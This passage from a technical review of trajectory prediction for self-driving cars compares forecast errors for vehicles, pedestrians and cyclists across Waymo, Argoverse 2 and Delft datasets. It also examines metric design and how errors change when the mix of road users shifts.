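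It is unclear how much of the error comes from the graph. Boekema and colleagues gave each class its own network weights and its own graph, with reversed lanes added for cyclists. Forecasts improved for every class, but slightly more on average for vehicles, whose graph stayed the same, than for cyclists. This suggests that the separate weights helped cyclists more than the reversed lanes did. Every version failed in some cases, including one where a cyclist turned into a one-way street and then pulled over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

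### Rare or hard to predict?

Vulnerable road users may be less predictable than cars. A car cannot move sideways, and its steering and brakes limit where it can be in three seconds. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes pedestrian motion as less constrained and "inherently stochastic" (partly random). Someone walking towards a kerb can stop, turn round or step into the road within about a second, and their track until then may look the same in all three cases. More data would help a model estimate how likely each outcome is, but not which one will happen. Cyclists can swerve too, and they travel faster than pedestrians, so a wrong guess leads to a larger position error.

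It helps to write the two explanations as parts of one formula. Baniodeh and colleagues model the loss as a floor plus terms that shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Adapted to a single class, this becomes

$$\bar L_c\approx E_c+\frac{A_c}{M^{\alpha}}+\frac{B_c}{N_c^{\beta}}$$

where $M$ is the number of weights in the model, $N_c$ is the number of examples of the class, and the other letters are constants to estimate from experiments. If cyclists are mainly too rare, the last term is large and more recordings would reduce it. If they are mainly hard to predict, most of the loss is in the floor $E_c$. The formula is a simplification, because it ignores anything the model learns about cyclists from other classes. The floor also depends on the inputs. A cyclist's glance over the shoulder might give away a turn, but a model that receives only positions, speeds and box sizes has no way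 to use it.

Some results suggest that the difficulty of predicting a class matters more than its rarity. In the Stanford drone recordings used in *Trajectory prediction for heterogeneous agents*, cars are 1.1% of the samples and cyclists 34.3%, yet one simple network had an average error of about 8 pixels for cars, 19 for pedestrians and 64 for cyclists. The comparison is rough because the result for cars varied by about 7 pixels between repeated runs, and the errors are not adjusted for speed.

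*UniTraj* (2024), a framework for training models on several datasets at once, includes a test in which a model called AutoBot learned to predict only pedestrians, so vehicles did not contribute to the loss. Adding Waymo's pedestrians to those from Argoverse 2 lowered minADE on Argoverse 2 from 0.67 m to 0.64 m and improved minFDE more, from 1.38 m to 1.24 m. The small gain in minADE could mean that the model was already near its lowest achievable error, but the added pedestrians also came from a different dataset, and a larger model might have made better use of them.

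Other results suggest that the models still had something to learn about rare classes. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* used traffic rules to adjust existing forecasts. Forecasts for buses, cyclists and pedestrians improved the most, while those for vehicles hardly changed, so at least some of the errors on the rare classes were avoidable. Erratic movement is not a good explanation for the errors on buses, which are rare but keep to lanes and cannot dart sideways.

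A class can also be easy to predict without any examples of its own, if it behaves like another class. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the paths of other road users, then tested them on Waymo's own car. The forecasts were reasonable. Ten miles of observing other road users helped about as much as two to three miles of examples from the car itself. Human safety drivers were at the wheel, so the car probably moved much like the other cars in the data. Cyclists have no such close match, so a shortage of cyclist examples is probably harder to make up for with data on other road users.

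Baniodeh and colleagues also measured the loss for each class as they increased computing power more than a hundredfold. The loss fell for pedestrians and cyclists as well as for vehicles, so larger models keep getting better at the rarer classes. The combined loss for all road users began to level off, which could mean it was nearing its lowest possible value, but they suggest that limited data, overlapping examples or the basic set of inputs could also explain this. They did not vary the mix of classes, so the results do not show how much a larger share of cyclists would have helped.

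How much of the error comes from rarity rather than difficulty probably depends on the size of the dataset. Argoverse 2 has so few cyclists that scarcity is likely to be a real problem. In a company's much larger internal data, more of the remaining error probably comes from difficult behaviour or missing inputs.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train the same model several times, keeping the training time and the total number of examples (say 100,000) fixed, but replacing vehicles with cyclists to raise the share of cyclists from 1% to 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. They would test every version on the same unseen cyclists. If the error kept falling until it was close to that for vehicles at similar speeds, rarity would be the main problem. If it levelled off early, well above that, the main problem would be difficult behaviour or missing inputs.

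Two more sets of training runs would make the answer clearer. In one, researchers would keep the same cyclists and remove vehicles, raising the cyclists' share of the data but not their variety. Any improvement in predicting cyclists would then come from their larger share of the loss. In the other, researchers would reduce the number of vehicles to match the number of cyclists. If the model still predicted vehicles better at similar speeds, rarity could not explain the difference.

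Some existing studies come close to this, but they also change other things. Boekema and colleagues used automatic labelling to add road users that the human annotators had not covered. This increased the number of cyclists to predict by 183%, pedestrians by 122% and vehicles by 91%, so the cyclists' share rose. Pre-training on the new labels improved the forecasts for all three classes, leaving aside vehicles faster than 10 m/s, which were rare in the training data. But the total amount of data also grew, and the automatic labels were less accurate than the human ones. *Trajectory prediction for heterogeneous agents* compares a balanced dataset with an unbalanced one, but the balanced one shows people carrying out tasks in a laboratory and the unbalanced one shows traffic on a university campus. It also varies the amount of training data from 90% of each dataset down to 10%, but it picks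 the examples at random, so the mix of classes stays roughly the same.

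## Which road users do current models predict worst?

On most measures, current models predict cyclists worst. Zhou and colleagues' model, ModeSeq, misses 17.1% of cyclists on Waymo's benchmark, compared with 11.3% of vehicles and 7.8% of pedestrians. A related model that predicts pairs of interacting road users misses 49.0% of those that include a cyclist. Pedestrians have the smallest errors in metres, mainly because they move slowly, but probably the largest relative to their speed. They also have by far the highest overlap rate, although some of that probably comes from people who actually walk close together.

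### Separate predictions

ModeSeq won the 2024 track of Waymo's competition for models that do not use lidar. The winning entry was an ensemble, which combines the forecasts of several trained models. Zhou and colleagues give its results by class, averaged over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds:

| Class | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | mAP (higher is better) | Overlap rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
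| Vehicles | 0.678 m | 1.405 m | 11.3% | 0.510 | 4.7% |
| Pedestrians | 0.341 m | 0.712 m | 7.8% | 0.471 | 26.2% |
| Cyclists | 0.685 m | 1.414 m | 17.1% | 0.419 | 7.4% |
| Overall | 0.568 m | 1.177 m | 12.0% | 0.467 | 12.8% |

The model's minADE differs by only 7 mm between cyclists and vehicles, but its miss rate is one and a half times as high for cyclists. This is partly because Waymo allows less error for slower road users before it counts a miss, and cyclists usually ride more slowly than cars drive. The cyclist errors may also vary more, with many good forecasts and a few very bad ones, but the averages cannot show this.

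Pedestrians have the lowest miss rate but a lower mAP than vehicles. This may be because the model usually includes a good path among the six it predicts for a pedestrian, but less often gives that path the highest confidence. That would matter for a planner that uses only the two or three most confident paths. The lower mAP could also come from a few unusual manoeuvres, because mAP gives equal weight to eight shapes of path, some of them rare.

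The gap between cyclists and vehicles is too large to be chance, because several thousand scenes in the validation set, about a tenth of the total, require a prediction for a cyclist, and Waymo built the test set in the same way. It is less certain that every leading model has this gap. Two other ensembles in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, MTR v3 (11.0%) and RMP Ensemble (11.1%), had slightly lower overall miss rates than ModeSeq, but the comparison does not report their results by class.

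The order of the classes has not changed since Waymo released the dataset. In 2021, the best simple network that Ettinger and colleagues tested missed 28% of cyclists, 24% of vehicles and 13% of pedestrians at eight seconds. Its miss rate for cyclists was about 1.2 times its rate for vehicles, compared with 1.5 times for ModeSeq. Predictions may have improved more for vehicles than for cyclists, but the two ratios are not strictly comparable because the 2021 figures cover only the eight-second forecast.

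### Interacting pairs

Zhou and colleagues also built Parallel ModeSeq, which makes joint predictions and won Waymo's 2025 competition for interacting pairs. Its errors are larger for every class:

| Class of the pair | minADE | Miss rate | mAP | Overlap rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle | 0.786 m | 28.4% | 0.406 | 13.3% |
| Pedestrian | 0.609 m | 36.0% | 0.303 | 29.1% |
| Cyclist | 0.916 m | 49.0% | 0.175 | 14.5% |

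These rows describe pairs of road users, and Waymo classifies each pair by the rarer class in it. A pair counts as a miss unless a single joint forecast places both road users within their limits. Every pair in the validation set includes a vehicle, and presumably every pair in the test set does too, so the 49.0% is the miss rate for a cyclist and a vehicle together.

A rough calculation can separate the two. Suppose the model misses any one vehicle with probability $q$, whatever the vehicle is paired with, and that the two misses in a pair are independent. The model gets both vehicles right in 71.6% of vehicle pairs, so

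$$(1-q)^2=0.716,\qquad q\approx 0.15$$

For a pair with a cyclist, whom the model misses with probability $c$,

$$(1-q)(1-c)=0.510,\qquad c\approx 0.40$$

The same calculation gives about 24% for pedestrians. On these assumptions, cyclists are still the worst class by a wide margin, and pedestrians are now worse than vehicles. The independence assumption is not exact, because one joint forecast has to fit both road users and they react to each other. The vehicles in mixed pairs may also differ from those in other pairs. A car that waits for a cyclist to pass is probably easier to predict than one that is merging, and if so, the cyclist accounts for even more of the misses.

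The distance errors are averages over both road users in a pair, so a similar calculation can separate them. If vehicles in mixed pairs have the same average error as vehicles in vehicle pairs, the pedestrian's error is 2 × 0.609 − 0.786 ≈ 0.43 m and the cyclist's is about 1.05 m. The errors in the table are therefore probably too high for pedestrians and too low for cyclists.

The mAP column is harder to interpret because Waymo sorts the pairs by the shape of one arbitrarily chosen road user's path before averaging. A pair in which a cyclist rides straight on and a car turns left could count as a left turn.

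The pedestrian miss rate is 7.8% when road users are predicted separately and 36.0% when they are predicted in pairs. The difference can't be attributed to interaction alone, because the two figures come from different models. The paired scenes are also harder, since Waymo's team searched for moments when road users affected each other. In addition, a miss on either road user counts as a miss for the pair.

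### Results for two other models

*PlanTRansformer* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026) describes PTR, a model that adds driving-route information to an earlier model, MTR, which Selzer and Flohr retrained for comparison. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists both models' scores on interacting pairs for each class of road user on its page *Joint Motion Prediction on Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD) (val)*. The average scores on that page match the 3.5% improvement in joint mAP that Selzer and Flohr report.

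| Class of the pair | MTR minADE | PTR minADE | MTR miss rate | PTR miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle | 1.013 m | 0.956 m | 39.1% | 38.8% |
| Pedestrian | 0.751 m | 0.746 m | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Cyclist | 1.105 m | 1.139 m* | 55.0%* | 55.5%* |
| Average | 0.956 m | 0.947 m | 45.0% | 44.9% |

Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the averages, assuming each average is the unweighted mean of the three classes. MTR's minADE is consistent with this assumption, since the calculation gives 1.105 m for cyclists, the same as the published value.

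MTR and PTR have the same order as Parallel ModeSeq. Cyclist pairs have the highest miss rate, and pedestrian pairs have a higher miss rate than vehicle pairs despite smaller errors in metres. The gap between pedestrian and vehicle pairs is one or two percentage points, compared with nearly eight for Parallel ModeSeq. The MTR and PTR results are for the validation set and the Parallel ModeSeq results are for the test set, so small differences between the models do not mean much.

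### How speed affects the ranking

Prediction errors in metres are low for pedestrians mainly because pedestrians move slowly. At 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian covers about 11 m in eight seconds, compared with 88 m for a car travelling at 11 m/s.

Waymo's limits for a match rise with speed, but they only double between 1.4 and 11 m/s, an almost eightfold increase in speed. The table shows the limits for an eight-second forecast at three example speeds.

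| Road user | Distance covered | Limit lengthways | Limit as a share of distance | Limit sideways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian at 1.4 m/s | 11.2 m | 3.0 m | 27% | 1.5 m |
| Cyclist at 5 m/s | 40 m | 4.1 m | 10% | 2.1 m |
| Car at 11 m/s | 88 m | 6.0 m | 7% | 3.0 m |

Relative to the distance covered, the pedestrian gets about four times as much tolerance as the car, which partly explains the pedestrian's low miss rate. Suppose a model predicts that someone will keep walking along the pavement, but they step off the kerb and walk along the edge of the road, 1.4 m to the side. At eight seconds, this forecast counts as correct, even though the most important thing to predict for a car about to drive along that edge is whether the person will be on the pavement or in the road.

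The exact limits are a little unclear. Waymo's rules page scales both by the road user's initial speed, as in the table. The supplement to Ettinger and colleagues' paper scales the sideways limit by $v_y$, which appears to be the sideways part of the speed. If so, $v_y$ is close to zero for almost all road users, and the sideways limit at eight seconds would be about 1.5 m for all three classes.

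With a fixed limit, the ranking can change completely. *Argoverse 2* counts a forecast as a match if it ends within 2 m of the true position, whatever the speed. The paper includes results for a simple method that finds similar recorded paths and reuses them, without a map:

| Class | Road users tested | minADE | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles | 8,713 | 2.62 m | 70% |
| Buses | 439 | 2.69 m | 73% |
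| Motorcyclists | 39 | 2.33 m | 61% |
| Cyclists | 87 | 1.48 m | 42% |
| Pedestrians | 677 | 0.69 m | 17% |

Here buses and cars have the highest miss rates, and cyclists have a fairly low one. With only 87 cyclists, their miss rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but that is not enough to change the order. The method is crude, and its errors provide little evidence about current models, but they do show that a fixed limit leads to more misses for fast road users. Because small errors on pedestrians can be more critical, *Argoverse 2* calls for better metrics but leaves their design to future work.

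### Errors relative to speed

One possible metric comes from research on scene flow, the task of estimating how each lidar point is moving between one frame and the next. *I Can't Believe It's Not Scene Flow!* introduced a score that sorts points by class and speed, then divides the average error in each speed band by the average speed there. For a class $c$ with a set $B_c$ of speed bands for moving objects, the score is

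$$\text{normalised error}_c=\frac{1}{|B_c|}\sum_{b\in B_c}\frac{\text{average error in band } b}{\text{average speed in band } b}$$

A perfect method scores 0, and one that treats every object as stationary scores 1 because its error equals the object's speed. Objects that hardly move have their own band, where the error isn't divided by speed, because dividing by a number near zero would give meaningless results.

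The method ZeroFlow XL 5x had an average error of only 4.9 cm on the usual score, but on the normalised score it captured less than 20% of pedestrians' motion. The paper's own method, TrackFlow, was just 1.5 mm better on the usual score, yet it captured about 60% of pedestrians' motion. Its normalised error was higher for pedestrians (0.40) than for cyclists and other people on wheels (0.26) or cars (0.18).

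Scene flow covers a fraction of a second, so these results do not carry over to forecasts of several seconds. The idea of dividing by speed does. As a rough illustration, ModeSeq's minADE can be converted into travel time, using the example speeds from the table of limits:

$$\frac{0.341}{1.4}\approx 0.24\text{ s},\qquad \frac{0.685}{5}\approx 0.14\text{ s},\qquad \frac{0.678}{11}\approx 0.06\text{ s}$$

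By this measure, pedestrians have the largest error, at about a quarter of a second of walking, followed by cyclists and then vehicles. The speeds are assumptions, and many vehicles in the dataset are turning or waiting. But with pedestrians at 1.4 m/s, their error would still be the largest unless vehicles or cyclists averaged less than about 2.8 m/s. Such low averages seem unlikely for either class because Waymo selected road users with interesting motion, though they are possible at busy junctions.

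Errors divided by speed are also an imperfect guide to safety. A half-metre error shifts the predicted position by the same distance whether the person was walking or cycling, and the planner uses that position to keep the car clear. A normalised score is most useful for checking whether a model has learned how a class moves. Errors in metres are still needed to judge how much room the car has to leave.

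### Why do pedestrian forecasts overlap with other objects?

ModeSeq's most confident path for a pedestrian runs into another object in 26.2% of cases. This figure may overstate how often the model predicts something physically impossible, because Waymo's metric counts any contact between the predicted box and another object's recorded box, however slight. A pedestrian brushing against a companion counts the same as one walking through a parked lorry.

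Suppose two pedestrians are walking side by side, with 0.9 m between their centres and a box 0.8 m wide around each of them. The boxes are only 10 cm apart, so a sideways error of 11 cm towards the other pedestrian would make them overlap. Two cars in neighbouring lanes might be 2 m wide with 3.5 m between their centres, which leaves a gap of 1.5 m, so the same error would not affect their overlap rate.

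Some boxes may overlap in the recording itself, so even a perfect forecast would be counted as an overlap. *trajdata* (2023), a software tool that gives many trajectory datasets a common format, includes a comparison of their quality. Collision rates for recorded vehicles are mostly below 5%, and the collisions typically come from errors in the boxes. According to the paper, this check works less well for pedestrians, because they walk in close groups and get in and out of cars.

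*Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (2023) gives more direct evidence by representing each pedestrian as a circle and checking whether the circles overlap in several well-known datasets. With a radius of 0.2 m, the circles of real pedestrians overlapped in four of the datasets. In one of these, some overlapped even with a radius of 0.1 m, so the pedestrians' recorded centres were less than 20 cm apart. Such overlaps were rare in uncrowded areas, but a box around a whole person is larger than either circle and would overlap more often.

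Older results on Waymo's data also suggest that pedestrian overlaps have little to do with accuracy. Ettinger and colleagues measured overlap rates for two simple models in 2021, one that assumes constant velocity and one small network:

| Class | Constant velocity, 2021 | Simple network, 2021 | ModeSeq |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles | 38.4% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Pedestrians | 29.8% | 22.9% | 26.2% |
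| Cyclists | 22.3% | 22.1% | 7.4% |

Overlap rates for vehicles and cyclists have fallen substantially, while the rate for pedestrians has hardly changed. If most pedestrian overlaps came from bad forecasts, better models should have reduced them too. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 figures are for the validation set and cover the whole forecast, while ModeSeq's are for the test set and average three forecast lengths. These differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap between the classes.

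Still, some of the overlaps are probably real mistakes. ModeSeq's training loss has no term that penalises collisions, so nothing directly discourages a path through another person or a parked car. The simplest way to estimate how many overlaps are mistakes would be to compute the overlap rate of the recorded paths. If it were 20% for pedestrians, only about 6 of ModeSeq's 26 percentage points would need another explanation. Ettinger and colleagues report the rate for their two models but not for the recordings. Until someone measures it, the 26.2% is weak evidence that models predict pedestrians badly.

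*ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated traffic, instead excludes contact between two pedestrians, or between a pedestrian and a cyclist, from its general collision rate. This avoids counting friends walking together as a collision, but it also misses a simulated cyclist riding straight through someone on a crosswalk. A better metric might report these contacts separately, or count them only when the boxes overlap more than they did at the start.

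### How an average can hide a class

ModeSeq's overall overlap rate of 12.8% is the simple average of its rates for the three classes, and it is not close to any of them. Waymo calculates its other overall scores the same way.

A pooled average depends on the mix of road users instead. If class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the test set and its miss rate rises by $\Delta$, the two averages change by

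$$\Delta_{\text{pooled}}=p_c\,\Delta\qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{plain}}=\frac{\Delta}{3}$$

If 80% of the road users were vehicles, 15% pedestrians and 5% cyclists, ModeSeq's miss rates would give a pooled average of 11.1%. If the cyclist miss rate then doubled to 34.1%, the pooled average would rise only to 11.9%, a change a reader could easily take for noise. The plain mean would rise from 12.0% to 17.7%.

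*SceneMiner* reports a pooled score for its forecasting component, which is only a by-product of the model. The average error at three seconds was 4.87 m for 31,348 vehicles and 2.21 m for 10,749 pedestrians. The pooled error was 4.20 m, which is much closer to the vehicle figure and hides how large the pedestrian error was relative to the distance walked. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian covers 4.2 m in three seconds, so an error of 2.21 m is about half that distance.

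The plain mean is more sensitive to rare classes, but it can still hide a class that gets worse. PTR's average minADE on interacting pairs is about 1% lower than MTR's. Its error is nearly 6% lower for vehicle pairs and less than 1% lower for pedestrian pairs, but about 3% higher for cyclist pairs.

PTR's design offers a possible explanation. Selzer and Flohr gave the model a list of lanes that each road user could reach, and sorted vehicles' intentions into left turns, right turns, driving straight on and standing still. Pedestrians and cyclists shared one category because their movements are less constrained. The additions could therefore help more with predicting vehicles. But Selzer and Flohr trained with one fixed random seed, and a 3% change could easily come from chance differences between training runs. PTR's mAP for cyclist pairs, calculated from the averages in the same way, rose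 slightly, from about 0.116 to 0.121.

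## What happens when a model meets a different mix of road users?

When a self-driving car moves to a new city, its model's overall accuracy can change for two reasons. The city may have more cyclists and fewer cars, so classes that the model predicts badly come up more often. Cyclists may also ride differently there, which makes the forecast for each cyclist worse. The effect of the different mix is easy to calculate and, on Waymo's figures, moderate. New behaviour and new streets can matter much more. One model's average error in Delft roughly doubled when it was trained on data from nuScenes instead of Delft. Researchers do not seem to have tested a change in the mix of road users on its own.

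### Changing only the shares

Write $p_c$ for the share of road users in class $c$ and $e_c$ for the model's error on that class. The overall error is

$$E=\sum_c p_c\,e_c$$

In a new city the shares become $p'_c$ and the errors $e'_c$, and the overall error changes by

$$E'-E=\underbrace{\sum_c (p'_c-p_c)\,e_c}_{\text{composition shift}}+\underbrace{\sum_c p'_c\,(e'_c-e_c)}_{\text{behaviour shift}}$$

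Composition shift is the change in overall error that comes only from a different mix of road users, while the model predicts each class as well as before. Behaviour shift is the change in error within each class. It may come mainly from people moving or reacting to each other differently, but it also includes the effects of unfamiliar street layouts, poorer maps and noisier tracks.

The results for ModeSeq and its joint version in the previous section allow a rough calculation of composition shift. Suppose the mix changes from 90% vehicles, 8% pedestrians and 2% cyclists to the mix in the Delft dataset, which is 30.8%, 50.5% and 18.8%. For interacting pairs, the miss rate in the Delft mix would be

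$$0.308\times 28.4\%+0.505\times 36.0\%+0.188\times 49.0\%\approx 36.1\%$$

| Measure | Car-dominated mix | Delft mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate, interacting pairs | 29.4% | 36.1% |
| Miss rate, separate predictions | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| minADE, separate predictions | 0.65 m | 0.51 m |

The miss rate for pairs rises because the model misses pairs with a pedestrian or cyclist more often than pairs of vehicles. The miss rate for separate predictions falls slightly because half of the Delft road users are pedestrians, who have the lowest miss rate. This just outweighs the increase from the extra cyclists.

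The overall miss rate falls only slightly in the Delft mix, but cyclists account for 30% of all misses, up from 3% in the car-dominated mix, and vehicles for only a third. Most misses now involve people with no vehicle body around them, so the small fall does not mean that Delft would be a safer place for the car to drive.

The calculation for pairs uses shares of road users in place of shares of pairs. Pairing road users at random and keeping only pairs that include a vehicle gives a similar rise, from about 30% to 38%. Pairs without a vehicle make up 1% of all random pairs in the car-dominated mix and 48% in the Delft mix. Neither calculation covers these pairs, because Waymo's interactive validation set has none.

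Composition shift does not affect the unweighted mean of the class errors. Anyone with a model's errors by class and a local traffic count can calculate how the shift will change the average error over all road users before the car arrives. Behaviour shift is harder to predict, and measuring it requires recordings from the new place.

### Do people in the same class move differently?

In *Learning to Predict Mixed-Traffic Trajectories in Urban Scenarios from Little Training Data* (2025), Prutsch and Possegger plotted 300 random three-second pedestrian paths and 300 cyclist paths from each dataset. Most pedestrians and most cyclists in Argoverse 2 moved in a straight line, while Delft's pedestrians often wandered and its cyclists turned and swerved more.

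Street design may explain part of this. Boekema and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on class-specific models that nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's data come from areas that largely separate pedestrians, cyclists and cars. In the centre of Delft, they share narrow streets, so a cyclist more often has to steer around someone.

For *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*, Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) recorded about 5,000 pedestrians on Indian streets from a moving car. Many were in places without signals or crosswalks. Some pedestrians hesitated, paused or changed direction after starting to cross, and drivers often did not give way. The dataset covers only pedestrians.

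SGNet, the best of the four forecasting models tested on IDD-PeD, had a mean squared error of 310 squared pixels over 1.5 seconds. Its error was 88 on PIE and 197 on JAAD, two earlier pedestrian datasets from more orderly streets. The square roots give typical errors of about 18 pixels on IDD-PeD, 9 on PIE and 14 on JAAD. Because IDD-PeD has its own training set, the higher error suggests that its streets are harder to predict, not that a model trained elsewhere failed there. Errors in pixels also depend on the camera, the distance to the pedestrian and the car's own movement. The car was standing still in many of PIE's frames, while the median speed in IDD-PeD was 30 km/h.

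A comparison within IDD-PeD avoids some of these problems. SGNet's error was 227 squared pixels for pedestrians who did not interact with the car and 581 for those who did. This suggests that forecasts would get worse in a city where more pedestrians negotiate with drivers to cross, even if the number of pedestrians stayed the same. But pedestrians who interact with the car are probably closer to it, so the same error in metres covers more pixels. A signal or crosswalk made less difference. The error was 281 where there was one and 329 where there was neither.

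### The Delft experiment

The 2024 Delft study by Boekema and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when a model moves from car-dominated data to a different mix of road users. It compared the lane-graph model PGP with P2T, which represents the map as an image and plans over a grid, and with a Kalman filter, which assumes constant velocity. Each forecast the next three seconds from half a second of history.

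To measure the domain gap, they trained PGP on nuScenes alone, on Delft data alone, and on nuScenes followed by Delft, then tested each version on the same Delft road users. Training on nuScenes alone gave much larger errors than training on Delft alone, but the reported size of the gap varies widely. *Multi-class Trajectory Prediction in Urban Traffic using the View-of-Delft Dataset* (Martens, 2023), a master's thesis on an earlier and smaller version of the data, found that minADE was 107.79% higher. The journal paper reports an increase of 2234%, which would make the error 23 times as large.

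The larger figure is hard to believe as a measure of an ordinary domain gap. PGP's minADE in Delft is 0.46 m on the official leaderboard, and 23 times that is almost 11 m. Predicting that everyone stands still would give an average error of about 2 m for a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s and about 8 m for a cyclist riding at 5 m/s.

The larger figure may be a misprint, or it may have a technical cause. The model in the journal paper is given the class of the road user whose path it predicts. In the nuScenes prediction task that class is always a vehicle, so the weights for the "pedestrian" and "cyclist" inputs may have received no useful training and produced wild forecasts. Martens describes the class input as a further change to the model, and the version that produced the 107.79% may not have had it. The smaller figure is safer to use.

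Even the smaller figure does not measure a simple change of mix, because the nuScenes version had probably never been trained to predict pedestrians or cyclists. The experiment therefore goes from no such examples to many, instead of from few to many. Both versions were tested on the same Delft set, so the class shares were identical and the entire difference comes from errors within the classes, not from composition shift.

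Training on nuScenes and then on Delft cut minADE by 32% compared with training on Delft alone. Much of what a model learns from cars elsewhere evidently helps in Delft, as long as the model is also trained on some local examples. The 32% reduction is larger than the 23% by which Prutsch and Possegger's own model, REM, improves on PGP, though they call the advantage of such training limited.

### Results by class in Delft

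Boekema and colleagues compared their three models on six splits of the Delft data into training and test sets. PGP did best overall, followed by the Kalman filter and then P2T. The filter did relatively well for vehicles, which mostly drove straight along their lanes, but was clearly worse than PGP for pedestrians and cyclists.

Prutsch and Possegger report results by class for PGP and four newer models on the official test set. Each model makes ten forecasts per road user. A case counts as a miss if every forecast strays more than half a metre from the true path at some point, so the miss rates are not comparable with Waymo's.

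| Model | Pedestrian minADE | Cyclist minADE | Vehicle minADE | Pedestrian miss rate | Cyclist miss rate | Vehicle miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGP | 0.27 m | 0.53 m | 0.76 m | 43% | 90% | 57% |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.34 m | 0.75 m | 0.54 m | 61% | 98% | 87% |
| EMP-D | 0.34 m | 0.72 m | 1.30 m | 64% | 93% | 82% |
| EMP-M | 0.26 m | 0.56 m | 0.56 m | 46% | 78% | 68% |
| REM | 0.25 m | 0.56 m | 0.41 m | 40% | 79% | 70% |

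Every model has its highest miss rate on cyclists, as on Waymo's benchmark, even though nearly one in five road users in these models' training data was a cyclist. The test set has only about 85 cyclists, so a miss rate near 80% is uncertain by eight or nine percentage points either way. This leaves the ranking of some models unclear, but the gap between cyclists and the other classes is mostly larger than the uncertainty.

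EMP-D is the strongest of the EMP and Forecast-MAE models on Argoverse 2, but it has the worst overall minADE in Delft. Its error is about three times REM's for vehicles and only about a third higher for pedestrians. A design made for cars does not explain this result very well, because a model biased towards vehicles should at least predict vehicles well.

The small training set is a better explanation. EMP-D is a larger model than EMP-M, and Delft has only 1,396 training cases. When Prutsch and Possegger had EMP-D produce five paths instead of ten, its minADE fell from 0.69 m to 0.56 m, although fewer paths would normally increase the error. With ten paths, each one probably had too few training examples.

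Some failures in Delft do involve the behaviour of vulnerable road users. In one scene from Boekema and colleagues, a pedestrian crossed the lane through a gap between a vehicle and a second pedestrian, but PGP predicted that the first pedestrian would walk into the vehicle. In another, a cyclist turned left at the last moment. Only P2T included the turn among its forecasts, but it did not account for another road user nearby.

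### Other differences between Delft and nuScenes

PGP had a lower minADE and miss rate when Boekema and colleagues trained and tested it on nuScenes than when they trained and tested it on data from Delft. Road users in Delft were slower, which should have lowered minADE there, so the results may understate how difficult prediction is in Delft.

Street layout could account for much of the 107.79% increase. A model trained on nuScenes, which researchers recorded in Boston and Singapore, could mispredict a delivery van on a canal bridge even with no bicycles in the scene. Because the increase is an average over all three classes, it does not show how much came from vans and how much from cyclists.

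The effect of using a map made for cars is also uncertain. Prutsch and Possegger built REM by adding the outlines of walkways, crosswalks and drivable areas to EMP-M's map. The average error fell by 28% for vehicles but only 2% for pedestrians, and stayed the same for cyclists. This is a single comparison on a small test set, but it gives little reason to think that missing walkways explain most of the errors for vulnerable road users.

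The tracks also differ because the Delft team labelled positions ten times a second, whereas nuScenes has labels only twice a second. Boekema and colleagues interpolated between the nuScenes labels to match the Delft rate. Half a second of history spans only one interval between nuScenes labels, so the model may have learned from unnaturally smooth histories that hid small changes in speed or direction.

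The model trained on nuScenes did worse in the transfer test even though nuScenes has about 32,000 vehicle trajectories for training, over twenty times the number of training cases in Delft. However, dataset size could help explain why PGP performs better when trained and tested on nuScenes than when trained and tested on the Delft data.

Comparing recordings from the same intersection at different times would remove differences in street layout. *INT2* (2023), a dataset of 612,000 one-minute scenes at intersections, treats rush hour and quieter periods at the same intersection as different domains. If the share of cyclists rises at rush hour, comparing errors by class across the two periods would show whether cyclists become harder to predict when they make up more of the traffic. Traffic density would also change, so researchers would have to compare periods with similar numbers of road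 users.

### Tests with vehicles only

A doubling of the error is possible without any change in the classes to predict. The main experiments in *UniTraj* cover only vehicles. They measure minFDE plus a penalty of up to one point for giving the closest path a low confidence. For a model called MTR, the results were:

| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
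| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |

On Argoverse 2, the version trained on nuScenes had more than twice the error of the version trained on Argoverse 2. On Waymo's data, it had about three and a half times the error of the version trained on Waymo. So the Delft result, taken by itself, is no larger than the gaps that occur when a model trained on vehicles in one dataset is tested on vehicles in another.

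Dataset size does not fully explain the gaps. UniTraj trained a smaller model, AutoBot, separately on 30,000 examples from each dataset, and each version still did best on the dataset it was trained on. The paper attributes some of the difference to variety, since turns make up about twice as large a share of Waymo's data as of the other two datasets.

Formats and labelling still differ between datasets, so the team also compared cities within a single dataset, nuPlan, using 10,000 vehicle samples from each. AutoBot's error in Pittsburgh was 2.4 after training there, 4.1 after training in Boston and 4.9 after training in Singapore. A large gap is unsurprising for Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, but training in Boston also raised the error by about 70%, even though traffic in both US cities drives on the right. The error in Boston rose less, from 2.2 after training there to 2.7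 after training in Pittsburgh, so a test in one direction can be a poor guide to the other.

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) found an even stronger asymmetry between Argoverse 2 and Waymo in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*. They gave both datasets the same format, with five seconds of history and a forecast of 4.1 seconds. QCNet, a large model trained on Waymo, had an average error of 0.34 m on Waymo and about twice that on Argoverse 2. The error of a much smaller model, which was also trained on Waymo and describes paths as polynomial curves, rose by 70%. When the smaller model was trained on Argoverse 2 instead, its single most confident forecast was slightly more accurate on Waymo than on Argoverse 2.

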